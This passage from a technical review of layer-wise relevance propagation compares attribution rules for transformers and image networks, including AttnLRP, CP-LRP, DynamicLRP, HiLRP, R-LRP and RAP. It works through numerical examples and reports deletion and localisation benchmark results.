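You et al. also compared the rules with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when a single feature is removed. In the linear attention networks, AttnLRP's correlation with these scores was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. The correlation for integrated gradients was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not ensure agreement with the scores either.

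A more realistic test used BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, on short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). You et al. left out a token by masking it so that the other tokens could not attend to it. They also ran deletion tests in both directions and measured the gap between the two score curves, which is larger for a better ranking.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
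|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On the short sentences, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. On the long reviews, the two methods barely differed, which You and colleagues attribute to the stronger correlations among words in long texts. AttnLRP did better in the deletion tests on one dataset, and CP-LRP did better on the other.

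You et al. replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's, first in one layer at a time and then in growing groups of layers, to locate the difference. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers. On SST, the best single layers to replace were around the sixth and tenth. They attribute the difference to the softmax rule, because attention in several of these layers is spread almost evenly. An even spread may be the softmax's default and not a response to the input, but relevance still flows along it. However, CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

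Leave-one-out is also unreliable as a standard for a whole text. On IMDB, its ranking produced a gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. A long review may contain several words that each support the prediction, so removing one changes little even if removing all of them would reverse it.

In the attention example, CP-LRP and leave-one-out disagree for another reason. CP-LRP measures what each token contributed at the original attention weights, while masking a token lets the remaining tokens take over its attention. Masking the first token raises the second token's attention weight to 1 and the output from 5 to 8, so the first token's leave-one-out score is 5 − 8 = −3. Masking the second token lowers the output to 4, so its score is 5 − 4 = 1. CP-LRP gives the two tokens scores of 3 and 2.

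### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself takes no account of the order of tokens, so transformers add information about positions. Many older models add a position vector P_i to the vector E_i that represents the token. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers did not assign relevance to positions separately. They apply the ε-rule to the sum, component by component:

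R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε) · R(P_i + E_i)

If the position contributes 1 to a component, the word contributes 3 and the sum has a relevance of 8, then the position gets 2 and the word gets 6. A heatmap of the words alone would leave out the position's 2. Ali and colleagues avoided this loss by taking the sum of the two vectors as the input, so their relevance for a word includes that of its position.

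The position vector acts much like a bias, since it is the same for every text at a given position. The same is true of rotary encoding, which most newer language models use. It rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In every layer, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix as a factor in a product and assign it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. The basic rule would treat the matrix as fixed weights and give it no relevance. Conservation does not require giving the matrix relevance, so the choice depends on what the explanation should include.

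They then add up only the positive relevances of a token's components and positions across all layers. This ranks the tokens, but their totals no longer sum to the score, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

Their tests on language models used the same two kinds of measure as Ali and colleagues. On LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, restoring tokens in order of relevance gave an area of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP, and the squared error fell from 7.63 to 6.52. On LLaMA 3, the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3 for answering multiple-choice questions and from 41.7 to 40.5 for predicting the next token.

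Position relevance alone performed about as well as AttnLRP and sometimes better than the combination. On Tiny-LLaMA, the error when restoring tokens was 8.07 for AttnLRP, 4.92 for the combination and 3.92 for positions alone. The 51% improvement that Bakish and colleagues report for their method on this model is the result for positions alone, while the combination reduced the error by 39%. When they removed tokens instead, the combination did slightly worse than AttnLRP (4.08 against 4.03).

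Combining the layers without separate positive sums for each lowered the area on LLaMA 2 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from discarding negative relevance rather than from including positions.

On DeiT, an image transformer, Bakish and colleagues' method did better than AttnLRP when the least relevant patches were masked first. Accuracy stayed higher for all three model sizes, by about 4 points on average. When the most relevant patches were masked first, their method was worse in half the comparisons. Their heatmaps covered more of the object, which helps to identify unimportant background but may make it harder to pick out the few patches that matter most.

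### LRP coefficients for finding circuits

Rules for products and normalisation also help researchers study the inside of a network. Researchers looking for circuits, the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour, often use activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy one neuron's activation from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This requires a new run for each neuron. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating the change as the difference between the two activations multiplied by a derivative.

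RelP (Jafari et al., 2025) replaces this derivative with a coefficient from LRP. The coefficient is c_i in the notation of the basic rule, where a neuron's relevance is R_i = a_i c_i. RelP multiplies c_i by the difference between the activations.

The vector (3, 4) shows why this can help. If the second run replaces the 3 with 0, the first normalised output falls from 0.6 to 0. The derivative predicts a fall of 3 × 0.128 = 0.384, while the LRP coefficient, which treats the normaliser as fixed, correctly predicts a fall of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. But if the second run replaces the whole vector with (6, 8), the output does not change. The derivatives correctly predict no change, while the LRP coefficients predict a rise of 0.6. LRP coefficients are therefore better suited to patches that change a vector's direction than to those that change only its length.

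### One rule for each operation

AttnLRP has rules for the components of a standard transformer, but new architectures keep introducing other components. Two recent methods are designed to avoid the need for a new set of rules each time.

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) present DynamicLRP, which assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication. When a network runs, the software library PyTorch records these operations in a graph to calculate derivatives. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards. Rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in the graphs of 15 networks, including models for speech, images and text.

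The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. The derivative of a + b with respect to either term is always 1, so PyTorch does not keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues back through the graph until it finds stored activations. It recalculates a and b from these, then carries out the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias call this a promise, and prove that the running time grows at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass.

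One test of DynamicLRP on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, replaced image patches with blurred versions, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse. The area between the two curves was 1.46, the same as for AttnLRP. Gradient × input scored −0.003, essentially no better than a random ranking, as one might expect in a network with many normalisation layers. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit's implementation of LRP.

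The equal scores on the transformer don't support AttnLRP's softmax rule, because Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in this test and sent relevance only through the last product in each attention block. Having a rule for every operation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation either. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. Bach and colleagues constructed this same split as a counterexample, because it gives evidence for and against a class the same sign. Assigning rules to single operations may also make the heatmap depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation, for example as (ab)c or a(bc).

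HiLRP, the method by Nishankar and colleagues, is for image transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to parts of the image. It sorts their operations into four types:

- Linear maps use the ε-rule or the γ-rule.
- Products of activations hold one factor fixed, so attention passes relevance through the values only.
- Normalisations and gates hold the normaliser or gate fixed.
- Operations that only rearrange activations copy their relevance to the original positions.

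Conservation carries over from one operation to the next, so these operations can be rearranged without a new derivation, but a new type of operation needs its own rule.

One overlooked normalisation layer is enough to make the total relevance vanish without causing an error message. HiLRP's program therefore stops if any such layer runs without its rule. To show the effect, Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five networks and used ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule. They recorded the sum of the pixels' relevances as a fraction of the score, and how often the most relevant pixel lay on the object:

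| Network | Sum, AttnLRP with gradients | Sum, HiLRP | On the object, AttnLRP with gradients | On the object, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

A heatmap whose values sum to zero can thus still point to the object in most images. The test is easy because most of the objects are large and central, and it doesn't check whether the relevances add up to the score. But HiLRP also leaves much of the score unaccounted for. Nishankar and colleagues prove that its individual operations conserve relevance, apart from biases and stabilisers, but only 13% to 77% of the score reaches the pixels, a gap they attribute to the γ-rule in the first layers.

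They also compared heatmaps with Shapley values for segments of 50 images. The rank correlation was 0.53 on Swin-T and PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients, reached 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 respectively. Each value has an uncertainty of about 0.06, so only the difference on EfficientViT-B2 is clear. The comparison left out AttnLRP, so we can't tell from it whether restoring the total relevance brings a heatmap closer to the Shapley values.

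On ViT-B, AttnLRP's softmax rule located objects better than HiLRP's default, which passes relevance through the values only, but the softmax rule's conservation error was more than twice as large. HiLRP performed worst on MobileViT-v2, where one normalisation layer covers the whole image, so each position depends on every other through the mean. Holding that mean fixed made the heatmaps worse without improving conservation, and Nishankar and colleagues have not found a rule that works for this layer.

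## Rules that replace the normalised share

For weighted sums, most of the rules so far divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to one number per connection, such as its contribution. Some proposals instead remove the sum from the denominator or separate the size of a contribution from its sign. Two 2026 papers keep proportional shares but derive them from general principles, one from information theory and the other from game theory.

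### Relative LRP: dividing by the number of inputs

Relative LRP (R-LRP) comes from Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It multiplies activation by weight, but replaces the pre-activation in the denominator with M_j, the number of inputs to neuron j:

R_i←j = a_i w_ij R_j / M_j

This formula is for dense layers. In other layers, R-LRP also multiplies a neuron's total by the fraction of the next layer's neurons that it feeds. The rule has no parameters to tune, and M_j is never close to zero.

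In the example network, every neuron after the inputs has two inputs of its own. The output neuron therefore sends 1 × 4/2 = 2 to h1 and 3 × 4/2 = 6 to h2, which divide it as follows:

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Message to x1 | Message to x2 | Sum of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 10 × 2/2 = 10 | −9 × 2/2 = −9 | 1 |
| h2 | 6 | 2 × 6/2 = 6 | 1 × 6/2 = 3 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | −6 | 10 |

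The relevances add up to 10, although the score is 4. Nyiri and Gibaru describe R-LRP as conserving the score up to a factor. This is a weak property, because any nonzero total is some multiple of the score. The factor also varies with the input. Doubling both inputs raises the score to 8 and changes the relevances to 128 and −48, so the factor grows from 2.5 to 10. Within the network, h1 passes on half of its relevance and h2 passes on 1.5 times its own.

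Compared with the basic rule, R-LRP multiplies all of a neuron's messages by z_j / M_j, so strongly active neurons count for more. The ε-rule has the same effect when ε is very large. In a dense layer, where M_j is the same for every neuron, the relevance patterns from the two rules differ only by a constant factor. In the example, x1 gets −2.67 times the relevance of x2 under both rules.

R-LRP therefore also depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but changes the relevances from 16 and −6 to 106 and −87.

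In networks with skip connections, relevance that returns through a block of layers can have a very different scale from relevance that bypasses it. Nyiri and Gibaru rescale each part to restore the total it had at the end of the block. The rescaling divides by a sum of relevances, which can be close to zero. They acknowledge this exception to their claim that R-LRP avoids small denominators.

### The diagnosis of small denominators

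Nyiri and Gibaru attribute the noise in the basic rule's heatmaps to small denominators. They first trained a network with three dense layers on 50-by-50-pixel images of handwritten digits on an uneven grey background. The network classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels that the basic rule ranked highest did not pick out the digits well. On VGG-16, they found the rule's results "quite disappointing".

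These examples show that the heatmaps are noisy, but not why, since Nyiri and Gibaru did not measure the denominators. As shown earlier, small denominators do no harm in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, as long as the denominators include the biases. Nyiri and Gibaru's formula for the basic rule omits the bias, which makes very large messages possible, so they may be right that small denominators cause the noise in that version.

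Small denominators do not explain the noise in general. When Gibaru and Nyiri later applied the basic rule to VGG-16, they counted each bias as an input, so small denominators could not enlarge the messages. The heatmaps were still noisy, and on average 92% of the score went to the biases. The network's noisy derivatives are a more likely cause of the noise.

The missing biases could also explain why the ε-rule produced numbers too large for the computer on ResNet-50 unless ε was greater than 1. Nyiri and Gibaru give a formula that adds ε without giving it the same sign as the sum. If a neuron's contributions add up to −0.01 and only its bias keeps it active, the denominator is exactly zero when ε = 0.01.

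R-LRP's developers tested it by keeping the highest-ranked inputs and setting the rest to zero. On photographs of cats and dogs, keeping 15% of the inputs gave 81% accuracy with R-LRP and 62% with the best competing rule. R-LRP also did better than the other rules on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 when only a small share of the pixels was kept.

Like a deletion test, this test can't show whether the totals mean anything. It also doesn't show that removing small denominators caused the improvement, because R-LRP also gives more weight to strongly active neurons. A comparison with an ε-rule that used a very large constant and correct signs would have helped to separate the two effects. The later comparison on VGG-16 did not include R-LRP.

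### Relative Attributing Propagation

On the digits, accuracy fell when Nyiri and Gibaru kept between about 20% and 80% of the pixels in order of signed relevance. They concluded that pixels with negative relevance matter too, and also ranked pixels by absolute value. Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), which Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) had introduced earlier, makes a similar change within the backward pass.

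Nam and colleagues start from a weakness of the αβ-rule, which can assign little relevance to an influential neuron. A neuron that strongly raises some neurons in the next layer and strongly lowers others receives large positive and negative messages, which can cancel. In a photograph of a dog, they found large relevance of both signs at the same places.

RAP first divides the score among the neurons that feed the output in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. Bach and colleagues had constructed this split as a counterexample. If h1's weight to the output were −1, the score would be 2, and h1 would get a relevance of 0.5 even though it lowers the score.

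In each layer below, the positive contributions to neuron j share its full relevance R_j, and the negative ones share an additional amount:

ν_j = R_j · |z_j⁻| / (z_j⁺ + |z_j⁻|)

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions. The layer now holds too much relevance, so RAP subtracts the excess in equal parts from every neuron with a nonzero activation. This restores conservation and makes the relevance of weakly influential neurons negative. For the pixels, RAP uses the z^B-rule instead.

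The lower layer of the example can still illustrate the general step. h1 has relevance 1 and h2 has relevance 3. The positive contributions to h1 pass 1 to x1, and the negative ones pass an additional 9/19 = 0.47 to x2. h2 passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, which brings their totals to 3 and 1.47. Subtracting half of the additional 0.47 from each leaves 2.76 and 1.24, which add up to 4.

x2 gets positive relevance because it is influential, even though it lowers the score. Negative relevance under RAP means that a neuron is comparatively unimportant. For example, a third input with a nonzero value but no effect on either hidden neuron would get −0.16, while x1 and x2 would get 2.84 and 1.32.

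Nam and colleagues tested whether RAP's positive relevance covers the object in a photograph. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs, they divided the area shared by the object and the positive region by the total area covered by either. On VGG-16, the average was 62.2% for RAP, 55.8% for the z+-rule and 50.9% for the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Methods trained specifically to find objects scored close to RAP, from 57.3% to 64.2%. But a heatmap can outline an object without showing why the network chose one class over another.

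They also set up to 4,000 pixels to zero, starting with the most negative relevance. The accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 hardly changed under RAP, but fell quickly under other methods that assign negative relevance. This confirms that the pixels RAP marks as negative are unimportant. The test is not fair to the αβ-rule, because its negative relevance is supposed to mark evidence against the class, and removing that evidence should affect the prediction.

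### Absolute values in the denominator

*Playing the network backward* lists RAP among later LRP variants together with a rule by Vukadin and colleagues (2024), relative absolute-magnitude LRP. The simplest way to normalise by absolute magnitude keeps the sign of each contribution and takes absolute values only in the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / Σ_k |z_kj| · R_j

The absolute values of a neuron's messages then add up to the size of its relevance, so cancellation cannot amplify them. At h1, the messages are 10/19 = 0.53 and −9/19 = −0.47. After adding the messages from h2, x1 has a relevance of 2.53 and x2 has 0.53.

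Normalising by absolute values does not conserve relevance. The inputs hold only 3.05 of the score of 4, and the whole loss occurs at h1, where the contributions nearly cancel. The ε-rule with ε = 1 removed more relevance from h2, which has no cancellation. Normalising by absolute values does not depend on a neuron's scale, because rescaling its incoming weights changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

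### Relevance as the flow closest to a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri derived the basic rule from a minimisation problem that also yields other rules. The problem takes a reference number ρ_ij for each connection, and its solution is the flow closest to those numbers among all flows that conserve relevance.

When no reference number is negative, dividing each by the total for its neuron gives reference shares q_i. Suppose a candidate flow uses the shares p_i instead. The relative entropy between them is

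Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The relative entropy is zero if the shares match the reference shares and positive otherwise. At h2, the contributions give reference shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so an equal split has a relative entropy of 0.5 log(0.75) + 0.5 log(1.5) = 0.06, using natural logarithms. Gibaru and Nyiri multiply this by the amount of relevance at the neuron and add up the results over the network.

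A neuron can always copy its reference shares without breaking conservation, because the shares add up to 1. Doing so at every neuron brings the total to zero, so the solution simply follows the reference. The familiar rules use these references:

| Rule | Reference ρ_ij | Values at h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | z_ij | 10 and −9 |
| z+-rule | z_ij⁺ | 10 and 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻ | 2 and −1 |

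References with negative numbers need an additional condition. Messages of 2 and −1 and messages of 2/3 and 1/3 both add up to 1 and have absolute values in the ratio 2 to 1, so comparing absolute values alone cannot distinguish them. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore require the messages to have the same signs as the reference, or all the opposite signs.

Every reference without negative numbers allows the same random-walk reading as the z+-rule, so the relevance of one region can be traced. Under the z+-rule, 1 of x1's 3 units of relevance came through h1 and 2 came through h2. Gibaru and Nyiri traced relevance this way on VGG-16 for 200 photographs of cats and dogs. In the median photograph, half of the relevance on the animal's head had passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. They note that this describes the flow under the chosen rule and does not test what the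 channels cause.

### Separate weights for each neuron

LRPN, Gibaru and Nyiri's version of the αβ-rule, conserves relevance even at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign, by giving those contributions all of the relevance. It also lets α and β vary from neuron to neuron, as long as α − β = 1.

This family contains the basic rule, which corresponds to α = 10 and β = 9 at h1. The γ-rule also belongs to it when activations are not negative and there are no biases. All these rules divide relevance in the same way within each sign, and differ in how much each sign gets:

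| Rule | Positive part at h1 | Negative part at h1 | Relevance of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 10 | −9 | 12 and −8 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 | 5.57 and −1.57 |
| LRPN, α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 and 0 |
| z+-rule | 1 | 0 | 3 and 1 |
| LRPN weighted by activity | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 and 1.67 |

The last row uses weights that depend on how active the neuron is. Gibaru and Nyiri divide each activation by the largest in its layer, give this fraction of the neuron's relevance to the positive contributions, and give the rest to the negative ones. The fraction is 1/3 for h1. They compare this to Hebb's principle, by which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, but the analogy applies only to how relevance is split, and the network's weights don't change.

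At h1, x2 gets positive relevance, twice as much as x1, because x2 nearly switched h1 off. Activity weighting thus assigns high relevance to an inhibiting input without showing that it is evidence against the class.

Falling back to one sign when the other is absent can still make the relevances jump, for example when a hidden neuron switches on and makes the first negative contribution to the output. In one of Gibaru and Nyiri's small networks, with α = 2 and β = 1, the relevances of two inputs and a bias jump from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4, while the score stays at 10.

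### Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation

Gibaru and Nyiri obtain a new rule by comparing the amount of relevance on each connection, rather than its share, with the reference. Contributions in the forward pass don't usually balance at each neuron, so a flow that conserves relevance can only approximate them.

Suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden neurons, each through a weight of 1. The first neuron contributes 4 to the output and the second contributes 1, for a score of 5. The z+-rule sends 4 back through the first neuron and 1 through the second. It uses only the last layer to determine this split, while Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation also uses the first layer.

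Let f and g be the amounts sent through the two neurons. At the minimum, the ratios of flow to reference, multiplied along each path, are equal:

(f/1) · (f/4) = (g/1) · (g/1)

So f = 2g, and since f + g = 5, f is 3.33 and g is 1.67. In a larger network, the method finds the flow by repeatedly adjusting one factor per neuron, a procedure similar to Sinkhorn's algorithm.

This compromise depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. If the first neuron's activation is 9 times as large and its outgoing weight is one ninth as large, the network's output is unchanged and the z+-rule still sends 4, but f rises to 4.29.

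Sinkhorn propagation did worse than the z+-rule in Gibaru and Nyiri's tests on VGG-16. It had an area between the two deletion curves of 0.329, compared with 0.431 for the z+-rule, and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. A version that starts from the z+-rule's flow and adds negative contributions at the same scale reached 0.427 but took 93 seconds.

### Propagation as a game

*Playing the network backward* derives attribution rules from two-player games. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network is the value of such a game, the result when both players play as well as possible. Play begins at the output and moves towards the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. A connection with a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.

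In the Stopping Game, a player who continues moves to a random input of the neuron, with probability proportional to the absolute weight, and the game multiplies the stakes by the sum of the absolute weights. At h1, the sum is 14 and the probabilities are 5/14 and 9/14, so x1 gets a weight of 5 for the first player and x2 gets 9 for the opponent. At h2, each input gets 1 for the first player. Subtracting the opponent's weights from the first player's gives 6 for x1 and −8 for x2, which are the derivatives of the score.

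In the Routing Game, the players choose the route themselves. The value of moving to an input is the logarithm of its contribution, and a reward for randomness makes the players spread their choices. They choose input i with a probability proportional to

|z_ij|^(1/τ)

among the contributions of the same sign. The temperature τ controls how strongly they prefer the largest. At h2, the shares of x1 and x2 are 2/3 and 1/3 for τ = 1, but 4/5 and 1/5 for τ = 0.5. Setting τ = 1 gives the αβ-rule. The derivation covers all values of α and β, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the z+-rule.

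Changing the game produces further rules. A lower temperature concentrates relevance on the main paths, and a risk-averse player puts less weight on neurons whose pre-activations are sensitive to input noise. The paper reports that, on ViT-B/16, one modified αβ-rule located objects better than all the methods it was compared with. This result supports that modification, but it is not evidence that networks work like games.

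### What the derivations leave open

Neither principle selects a rule by itself. In the entropy formulation, every reference whose values sum to a nonzero number at every neuron has a solution with zero relative entropy. The absolute contributions are one such reference, so the split that Bach and colleagues rejected satisfies the principle just as the basic rule does. The principle excludes rules that do not conserve relevance, such as the ε-rule and R-LRP, but the problem already required conservation.

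Sinkhorn propagation involves a compromise, so its solution doesn't simply copy the reference. But someone still has to choose the reference, and the result also depends on how the network happens to scale its neurons.

The games raise the same difficulty. Matching the network's computation favours τ = 1, because solving the Routing Game at another temperature would change the activations. But it does not determine α and β, or which game to use. For the same network and input, the Stopping Game leads to the derivatives and the Routing Game to the αβ-rule.

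The derivations are still useful because they expose assumptions that are easy to miss in a formula. For example, Gibaru and Nyiri's version of the αβ-rule makes explicit that the original needs both positive and negative contributions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose hidden values can be negative, the plain z+-rule lost 45% of the score in the median photograph. The loss occurred at additions where both terms were negative, and the fallback prevented it. But whether activation times weight is the right reference depends on what the explanation should measure.

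## Choosing rules layer by layer, and what comparisons show

Most LRP users now apply a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers, rather than a single rule for the whole network. The example network has used one since the ε-rule was introduced, with the basic rule at the output and another rule below it. The usual composites have plausible justifications, but a derivation can't show which one is best, so researchers compare rules experimentally. The results depend heavily on the network and the measure.

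### The usual recipe for image networks

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, described a recipe that had spread among researchers on the strength of how its heatmaps looked:

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layers near the output | Basic rule, or ε-rule with a small ε | Keep the evidence that separates one class from another |
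| Convolutional layers | αβ-rule with α = 1 or 2 | Limit noise |
| First layer | Flat rule or z^B-rule | Avoid treating a pixel value of 0 as "nothing there" |

Negative contributions matter most near the output, because they distinguish a cat from a dog when the image contains both. The basic rule keeps them, whereas the z+-rule drops them and would make the relevances for the two classes more alike. The basic rule is also noisy, but VGG-16 has only three dense layers, so the noise has few layers in which to build up.

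The convolutional layers are more numerous, and the basic rule's noise becomes a serious problem in them. The αβ-rule limits this noise. The γ-rule, the other common choice for these layers, also limits it and conserves relevance.

The first layer needs its own rule because zero is an arbitrary value for a pixel. Users can also extend the flat rule to higher layers to make a heatmap coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explained VGG-16's scores for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on a photograph of both animals. Without the flat rule, the composite picked out details such as the pattern of the cat's fur. Using the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers merged the details into larger patches, and using it in every convolutional and pooling layer left only a blurred region around each animal. The heatmaps for the two classes differed in all three versions because the dense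 layers had already separated them. The flat rule would be useless in the dense layers because it would give every neuron in the layer below the same relevance.

A composite conserves the score only if each of its rules does. If it includes the ε-rule or the αβ-rule with α = 2, the total relevance at the pixels may be well above or below the score, even when the heatmap looks convincing.

### Merging batch normalisation first

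Many image networks place a batch normalisation layer after each convolution. During training, it rescales a neuron's pre-activation z using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. Once training is over, it uses a fixed mean m and standard deviation s, together with a learned scale g and shift t:

y = g · (z − m) / s + t

Since z is itself a weighted sum plus a bias b, one can substitute it into this formula:

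y = Σ_i a_i · (g w_i / s) + g · (b − m) / s + t

This is again a weighted sum, with weights g w_i / s and a new bias, so one linear layer can replace the two without changing any output. Merging can change the relevances, however, because most LRP rules give different relevances for two linear layers in a row than for the single layer that computes the same function.

Suppose x1 and x2 contribute 3 and −5 to a neuron, so z = −2. The normalisation has m = 0, s = 1, t = 0 and a scale of g = −1, which turns −2 into 2. ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged, and the neuron's relevance is also 2. If the program treats the two layers separately, the z+-rule passes the 2 back through the normalisation, because −2 × (−1) is a positive contribution. In the linear layer, only x1's contribution of 3 is positive, so x1 gets all of the relevance. But x1 lowered the output, since the normalisation reverses the sign.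 If the program merges the layers first, the contributions are −3 and 5, and x2 correctly gets all of the relevance.

The basic rule gives −3 and 5 in both cases. The composite needs the merger because of the other rules it contains.

If the normalisation comes directly before a linear layer, one can merge it into that layer in the same way. A ReLU between the two prevents this. LayerNorm can't be merged because it computes a new mean and standard deviation for every input. Merging also moves m and t into the bias, so a composite still has to handle the relevance that the bias receives.

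### What deletion curves reward

A deletion test that removes only the most relevant parts has a weakness: any removal damages the image, so the score may fall whatever the heatmap says. The area between perturbation curves (ABPC), the measure behind several of the results above, therefore compares two orders of removal:

ABPC = area under the least-relevant-first curve − area under the most-relevant-first curve

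Both curves contain the general damage from removal, so much of it cancels. A random heatmap gets about zero.

In the example network, both curves start at 4 and end at 0. The score is 1 after removing only x1 and 12 after removing only x2, so every rule that ranks x1 above x2 gets the same gap of 12 − 1 = 11, whether its relevances are 12 and −8 or 3 and 1. The w²-rule, which ranks x2 higher, gets −11. The measure shows that the w²-rule has the order wrong, but it can't show that the z+-rule has the sign of x2 wrong.

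The result also depends on what replaces a removed part and how large that part is. Black squares may disrupt a network more than blurred ones. Most tests remove patches and add up the relevance within each, so relevance that alternates in sign from pixel to pixel largely cancels out, even if each pixel's value is correct.

### What localisation and known answers reward

Localisation measures ask how much of the relevance lies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues added up the positive relevance inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object, and divided it by all the positive relevance in the image:

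μ = R_in / R_tot

An evenly coloured heatmap gets a high share if the object fills the image. They therefore also used a weighted version, which divides μ by the fraction of the image that the box covers, so that an even heatmap always scores 1. However, the weighted average depends mainly on small objects, because the score can reach 20 for a box covering 5% of the image but only 1.25 for one covering 80%.

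Gibaru and Nyiri used a different version, relevance mass accuracy, which counts the absolute values of the relevances and uses the object's outline instead of a box. The treatment of signs can reverse a comparison between rules. Suppose x1 were the object and x2 the background. The basic rule gives them relevances of 12 and −8, so it would score 12/12 = 1 if only positive relevance counts and 12/20 = 0.6 if absolute values count. The z+-rule gives them 3 and 1, so it would score 0.75 either way, which is below the basic rule's first score but above its second.

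Localisation is also a fair test only if the network relies on the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap would score badly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this assumption by painting over either the object or its surroundings with the data set's average colours. On average, the score for the correct class fell further when they covered the object, especially if it was small. The assumption is therefore reasonable for an average over thousands of images, though it may fail for any one of them.

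Arras and colleagues, who proposed relevance mass accuracy, avoided part of this problem by building CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple shapes, which records the objects that matter for each answer. But Sixt and Landgraf's experiment showed that a z+ heatmap can highlight those objects without explaining the answer.

Because of that failure, class dependence has to be measured separately. Gibaru and Nyiri compute heatmaps for the two highest-scoring classes and take the rank correlation of their absolute values. A correlation of 1 means both heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because both noise and real differences between the classes lower it.

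### Composites against uniform rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to compare composites quantitatively against uniform rules. They ran the image classifier CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, many of which contain objects of several classes, and the deeper classifier VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, each labeled with only one class. They always explained the score of the correct class, even if the network had predicted another.

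| Rules | VOC, share in box | VOC, weighted | ImageNet, share in box | ImageNet, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 0.532 | 2.72 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 0.535 | 2.60 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.66 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.480 | 2.13 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1 in every layer | 0.403 | 1.49 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
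| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.94 | 0.710 | 1.64 |
| Even heatmap | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

On VOC, the composites clearly did better than either uniform rule by both measures. This supports the recipe for photographs with objects of several classes, where it should help most. The αβ-rule with α = 1 did even worse than the basic rule, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to its tendency to highlight every object in the picture.

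The ImageNet results are less clear. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites consistently outperform other methods, and the weighted scores support this. But by the unweighted share, the uniform αβ-rule with α = 1 scored 0.699, higher than the 0.690 for composites with α = 1. Guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely depend on the class, came within 0.004 of the best composite. A method can do well on a photograph with a single large object just by finding that object.

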